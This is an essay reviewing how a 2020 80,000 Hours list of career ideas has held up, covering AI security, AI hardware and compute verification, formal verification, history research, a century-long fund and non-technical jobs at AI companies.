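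By September 2026, the site's menu listed nine "AI-focused career paths", including AI security and AI hardware, and eight "other top paths", with journalism first and founding new organisations third. The menu, which appears on pages such as 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, is only a selection. It omits research management and public thought leadership, which were both among the top careers in June.

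### How the advice itself changed

Information security changed the most. Koehler's 2020 entry included advice for beginners. *AI security*, 80,000 Hours' current review, recommends the career mainly to people who already have security experience. It argues that security experts can learn what they need about AI fairly quickly, while AI specialists would need far longer to learn security and to think like an attacker. It advises experienced people to start applying for jobs now, and beginners to quickly learn one narrow area, join an AI research fellowship or work at a leading research group.

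This advice relies heavily on urgency. Someone who began training in 2026 could have five years' experience by 2031. That would still be useful if AGI arrives between 2030 and 2035, which staff now think is more likely than its arriving before 2030. The preference for experienced applicants makes more sense as a description of what employers want than as a reason for a talented student to choose something else.

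The subject has also narrowed. In 2023 the charity wanted security experts to protect biology laboratories as well as AI companies, but the current review is about AI. It covers protecting AI systems from outside attackers, stopping AI systems that work against their own developers, and checking that countries and companies obey agreements on AI. Checking compliance might mean tracking advanced chips or proving what a developer has used them for. Koehler listed a similar task under AI hardware in 2020, and it is now a substantial part of another career.

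Formal verification is now there too. Staff write that experts in it can "do a lot of good" in security research by setting high standards at a time when people badly need to verify what AI systems produce. This role is better supported than solving parts of the alignment problem, and it is close to what Rohin Shah advised in 2020 for people interested in cybersecurity.

The advice on AI hardware has changed much less. Staff shortened the title in 2026, but the summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware* still closely follows what Grunewald wrote in 2023. Koehler had suggested several uses for the skill, but since 2023 the charity has concentrated on AI governance, where hardware experts can advise on policy or do research. The charity has made AI hardware a top career but has not resolved its main doubt from 2020, the lack of a strategy for such experts. 80,000 Hours' *Expert in AI hardware*,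 the version online in late 2025, listed drawbacks including "a lot of uncertainty about what needs to be done" and a real possibility of causing harm.

The clearest changes to careers in communication and research support are in how the charity groups and describes them. It now calls becoming a public intellectual "public thought leadership", meaning developing a profile and spreading important insights, and still lists journalism separately. Research managers and personal assistants no longer share an entry. In 2020, anon_ea had complained that Koehler made research managers sound like helpers, but there is no evidence that this comment led to the change. In 2025 the charity described research managers as people who guide, coordinate and promote the best work, and in 2026 it said they multiply their impact "by growing research capacity".

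## What the list changed for readers and how its predictions turned out

Koehler hoped the list would give people "some fruitful ideas to explore", and at least one reader explored an idea at length. In January 2021, a graduate student who posts as Toph published *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Toph worked in a field close to quantum computing hardware and had found the list while trying to choose a career. Koehler had briefly suggested four ways a hardware expert might help, and Toph spent about 100 hours working out what jobs each might involve.

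The essay ended with Toph's plan to take an online course in photonics (which uses light to carry or process information), do an internship in AI hardware, join a reading group on technology policy and apply for a fellowship that places scientists in the US government. After that, Toph hoped to work in industry for about five years, then take a temporary post at a government research agency. The fallback was a job in quantum computing. The essay is good evidence that the list changed what one person studied and planned, but it doesn't show what career followed, and Toph expected the next year's experience to change the plan.

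An undergraduate in electrical engineering asked Toph for career advice in the essay's comments. The Centre for Effective Altruism awarded the essay fourth place in its forum prize for that month, and 80,000 Hours later recommended it in its review of AI hardware careers.

A second reader, who had left a doctorate in mathematics after about ten years of programming and cybersecurity work, got the idea of formal verification from the list but found no promising openings in that field or in technical security work. People who recommended security careers seemed to want others to gain experience for later, and this reader already had it. The reader chose a doctorate in computational healthcare over a job forecasting floods at Google.

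### What happened to the history idea

Michael Aird first listed his history topics in a comment under *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths*. Koehler asked him to turn the comment into something the charity could link to, and on 8 July 2020 he published *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate*. He added a tenth topic, the harm done by people with unusually high levels of traits such as sadism and narcissism. He also explained how the research might affect decisions. For example, knowing how often social movements collapse could help donors judge whether to fund projects that depend on effective altruism surviving for decades.

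Jamie Harris of the Sentience Institute, which studies how moral concern expands, replied with nine more topics. Before the list came out, the institute had published studies of the British antislavery movement and the campaign against the US death penalty, looking for lessons for farmed animal advocates. Koehler and Aird therefore didn't prompt those studies. Harris also guessed that social scientists would usually do this work better than historians, which strengthens the case for entering the field through economics.

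In October 2020, a forum user named Mauricio published a study of how excluded groups had gained political protection, a subject close to one of Aird's topics. The shorter version, *What Helped the Voiceless?*, argued that these groups usually won rights because they could resist or because someone powerful needed them as allies. Britain, for example, passed emancipation within two years of the largest slave rebellion its empire had faced. Future generations can't rebel or offer an alliance, so Mauricio thought their prospects were poor. 80,000 Hours had been more hopeful, writing that moral concern seemed to have grown over time and would probably extend further to animals.

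Mauricio's study was an example of the historical research with practical lessons that Koehler had wanted. Mauricio linked to Aird's post, but did the research through a summer university programme and may have chosen the subject without its influence. Mauricio was also not a professional historian, so the study continued the pattern Aird had complained about.

Forum users were still linking to Aird's topics in 2023, when discussing a history consultancy for longtermists and a doctorate on moral progress. 80,000 Hours' list appeared in *Every Forum Post on EA Career Choice and Job Search*, an October 2025 guide whose compiler tried to leave out posts that wouldn't help someone choose a career. People still found both posts useful enough to share, but the links don't show whether anyone became a historian after reading them.

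### Why the effect is hard to measure

80,000 Hours counts "plan changes", meaning changes to people's career plans that it helped cause. Todd (2020), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reported a net increase of 11 "top plan changes", after staff added 12 and removed one that they had re-evaluated. Staff investigate these cases in depth because the charity thinks they account for most of its impact. Todd also reported 188 "criteria-based" changes, from a quicker system that covers more people. The review's summary doesn't break down either figure by career, and both include the effects of the podcast, job board and personal advice.

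The review also came too early to show much of the list's effect on readers. Todd first sent it to donors in November 2020, five months after Koehler posted the list, and Toph didn't expect to graduate until spring 2022.

Asking people what changed their minds can overstate 80,000 Hours' influence. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the largest changes in the charity's 2018 evaluation, in more detail, what they would have done without it. Some gave the charity a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the evaluation had overstated the charity's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. Staff then reviewed their records, and five of their highest-rated changes failed a stricter test. 80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found in 2019.

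This isn't a reason to halve the 2020 figures, because by then staff were using a standard close to Cotra's. But staff had been especially over-optimistic about people with existing ties to effective altruism, because the community often helps its members change careers anyway. Koehler posted the list on that community's forum, so many of its first readers probably had such ties.

In information security, the list's influence is also hard to separate from that of the charity's other efforts. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser had already made the case for the career in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), where GCR means global catastrophic risk, and linked to a form through which 80,000 Hours could contact people about security jobs. In 2023, 80,000 Hours also told its newsletter subscribers that it was promoting the career. Someone who entered the field in 2024 might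 have read the list, the 2019 article and the newsletter, and might not remember which one persuaded them.

### The demand for security specialists

Zabel and Muehlhauser's prediction of high demand, which Koehler repeated, looks right so far. 80,000 Hours wrote in its 2026 review that AI security was short of people "across the board". The worst shortages were in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and few people combined deep security experience with an understanding of modern AI. The mathematician with ten years' experience had found no suitable opening in 2020, but in 2026 the charity was telling people with security backgrounds to apply at once.

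This evidence comes from an organisation that wants people to enter the field, and the review doesn't count vacancies. Still, there are good reasons for demand to have risen. In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the general release of its AI model Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The team behind the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in all of the previous year. Developments like these would have created work for security specialists even if Koehler had not written the list.

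Later events also partly support Bruce Schneier, who doubted in 2019 that AI and biology deserved special emphasis. AI did turn out to be central, but better security is needed far beyond AI companies and biology laboratories. Anthropic said its Mythos model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

If security professionals can learn about AI as quickly as the charity thinks, AI companies can recruit from the whole profession, and a reader of the list has less of an advantage over other applicants. That reader might make more difference working on worst-case scenarios, which the charity says attract far fewer security professionals.

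### Export controls and proof of computing use

Koehler's suggestion about export controls linked to a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. Toph's essay summarises the brief's reasoning. Software is easy to spread and hard to regulate, but only a few companies make the equipment needed for the most advanced chips. A government that controls the equipment therefore has some control over who can develop advanced AI.

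In October 2021, Lennart Heim wrote in *Transformative AI and Compute* that it was "somewhat likely" that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly in the coming decades, and might even classify it as a weapon. About a year later, in October 2022, the United States imposed harsher restrictions on exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. This created new questions for people who understand chips, such as how smugglers get them into China, in what quantities, and how to stop the smuggling. IAPS, where the person who wrote the charity's hardware review worked, published a study of these questions.

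Koehler picked a subject that soon became important, but there is no sign that readers who followed the advice caused the field to grow. The think tank had written its brief before the list came out, and the United States had its own strategic reasons to restrict exports. Those readers could still have joined the field as it grew.

Koehler's other idea, helping AI projects prove how much computing power they use, also had some research behind it. Toph found proposals in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report that recommended building security features into AI chips and measuring one project's computing use in great detail. By 2026, 80,000 Hours was describing more specific methods, such as chips that could send a registry a digitally signed message proving their identity and location, and packaging that could reveal tampering.

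Companies have begun to hire for this work. Lucid Computing in San Francisco advertised on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for an engineer to help build hardware for "verifiable AI computation". The job is very close to the work Koehler described, though one advertisement can't show how large the field is or whether its methods work. To support an international agreement, those methods would have to withstand a national government trying to cheat.

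The best figures on the field's size are from mid-2023, when 80,000 Hours estimated that the equivalent of 3 to 12 full-time workers focused on existential risk were forecasting AI progress through hardware. Another 10 to 20 were working on other parts of compute governance, which uses control over computing power to govern AI. The reviewer made these estimates by asking around and counting known people. There is no matching count for 2020, so the growth rate is unknown. But the field was so small that even two or three people entering because of the list would have been a noticeable share.

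Toph at first doubted that one more hardware expert would improve forecasts much, because Cotra had already written a detailed report on when advanced AI might arrive. A researcher working on hardware forecasts disagreed in the comments, because the report relied on the sale price of chips, which leaves out electricity, data centres and networking, and because the researcher had struggled to get enough time with hardware experts. When the engineering student asked for advice, Toph leaned towards hardware security as the best single option, because it was relevant to many of the other paths and less likely to speed up AI without making it safer. That guess now looks sound, given the shortages the charity reported in 2026.

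Some people made the kind of move Koehler had in mind without any known connection to the list. Tim Fist was head of strategy and governance at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company, before working on computing policy at think tanks, according to MATS's *Timothy Fist*. That job already combined hardware and governance, so he may not have needed 80,000 Hours to suggest the move.

### Cheaper proofs and missing specifications

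Koehler wrote in 2020 that proof assistants were "not very highly developed" and that improving them could be very valuable. They have since become far more powerful in combination with AI. In July 2024, DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 2026, AI systems were also writing Lean proofs of new research results.

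AI can now write out the small details that used to make proof assistants slow, so Rohin Shah's complaint about their speed is much weaker than it was.

Faster proofs do less to answer his other objection, that checking an implementation doesn't address the main danger from AI. AlphaProof had exact statements to prove because people had first translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what makes an AI system safe.

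Suppose a company wants to prove that its model will never help anyone build a biological weapon. Someone first has to define "help" in terms of the model's input and output text. The definition would have to cover a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together, while still allowing the model to teach ordinary biology. If the definition misses a case, the model can still be dangerous even with a flawless proof.

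Formal verification works better where people can state the requirement precisely. A commenter on the list had met someone who used an automated solver to check that a railway switching system worked as expected. Engineers can specify that no two trains are ever sent onto the same stretch of track, or that a program never reads another user's data. Making proofs easier to produce should make many more checks of this kind practical. This supports Koehler's hopes for cybersecurity much more than the hopes for alignment.

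Shah thought one possible way around the problem was to verify specifications that a system had learned or that depended on a neural network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. He expected people to do this with verification methods other than proof assistants. The person who had worked on proof assistants as an undergraduate thought these methods and proof assistants had more in common, because the automation might look much the same. Even if that is right, someone would still have to check that the learned specification captured what people wanted.

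Now that proofs are easier to produce, verification is more useful, but someone choosing a career gains less of an advantage from learning to write proofs by hand. The scarcer skills are now likely to be deciding what to prove and noticing what a specification has left out. Koehler's entry was mostly about improving the tools and applying existing techniques, and AI companies have since done much of the work of improving the tools by building better general-purpose models.

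### The century-long fund and jobs at AI companies

Founders Pledge launched a long-term fund, the Patient Philanthropy Fund, in 2021, but it had been exploring the idea before Koehler's list came out. The difficult part is making such a fund last for more than a century, and five years is too short to test that. History may offer better evidence. Harris suggested studying why some churches, royal families, armies, banks and companies have lasted for centuries when others have not.

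Such a fund also fits awkwardly with 80,000 Hours' current focus on the next decade of AI, because a donor who shared that focus would have a strong reason to spend the money now.

Koehler's warning that some non-technical jobs at AI companies might only appear to help safety is the hardest of the five to test, because outsiders rarely see what difference a particular employee makes. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 gives some reason for concern. Leike, who had co-led the company's research on controlling very capable AI, said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Someone supporting a safety team from operations or communications would probably have had even less influence over the company's priorities than Leike, a senior technical researcher.

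Pay can make the problem worse. In its hardware review, 80,000 Hours warned that industry jobs with unclear or harmful effects may be more attractive than policy or research jobs that do more good but pay less. It suggested people who might find it hard to leave should save more than usual or donate everything they earn above a set amount. The same advice would suit a recruiter or project manager at an AI company who begins to doubt that the job is helping.

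A person considering one of these jobs could ask what the previous holder changed. One of Koehler's examples is an internal review of social impact. It would be a bad sign if the review had never delayed or altered a project, although researchers might have dropped their riskiest ideas because they knew the review was coming.
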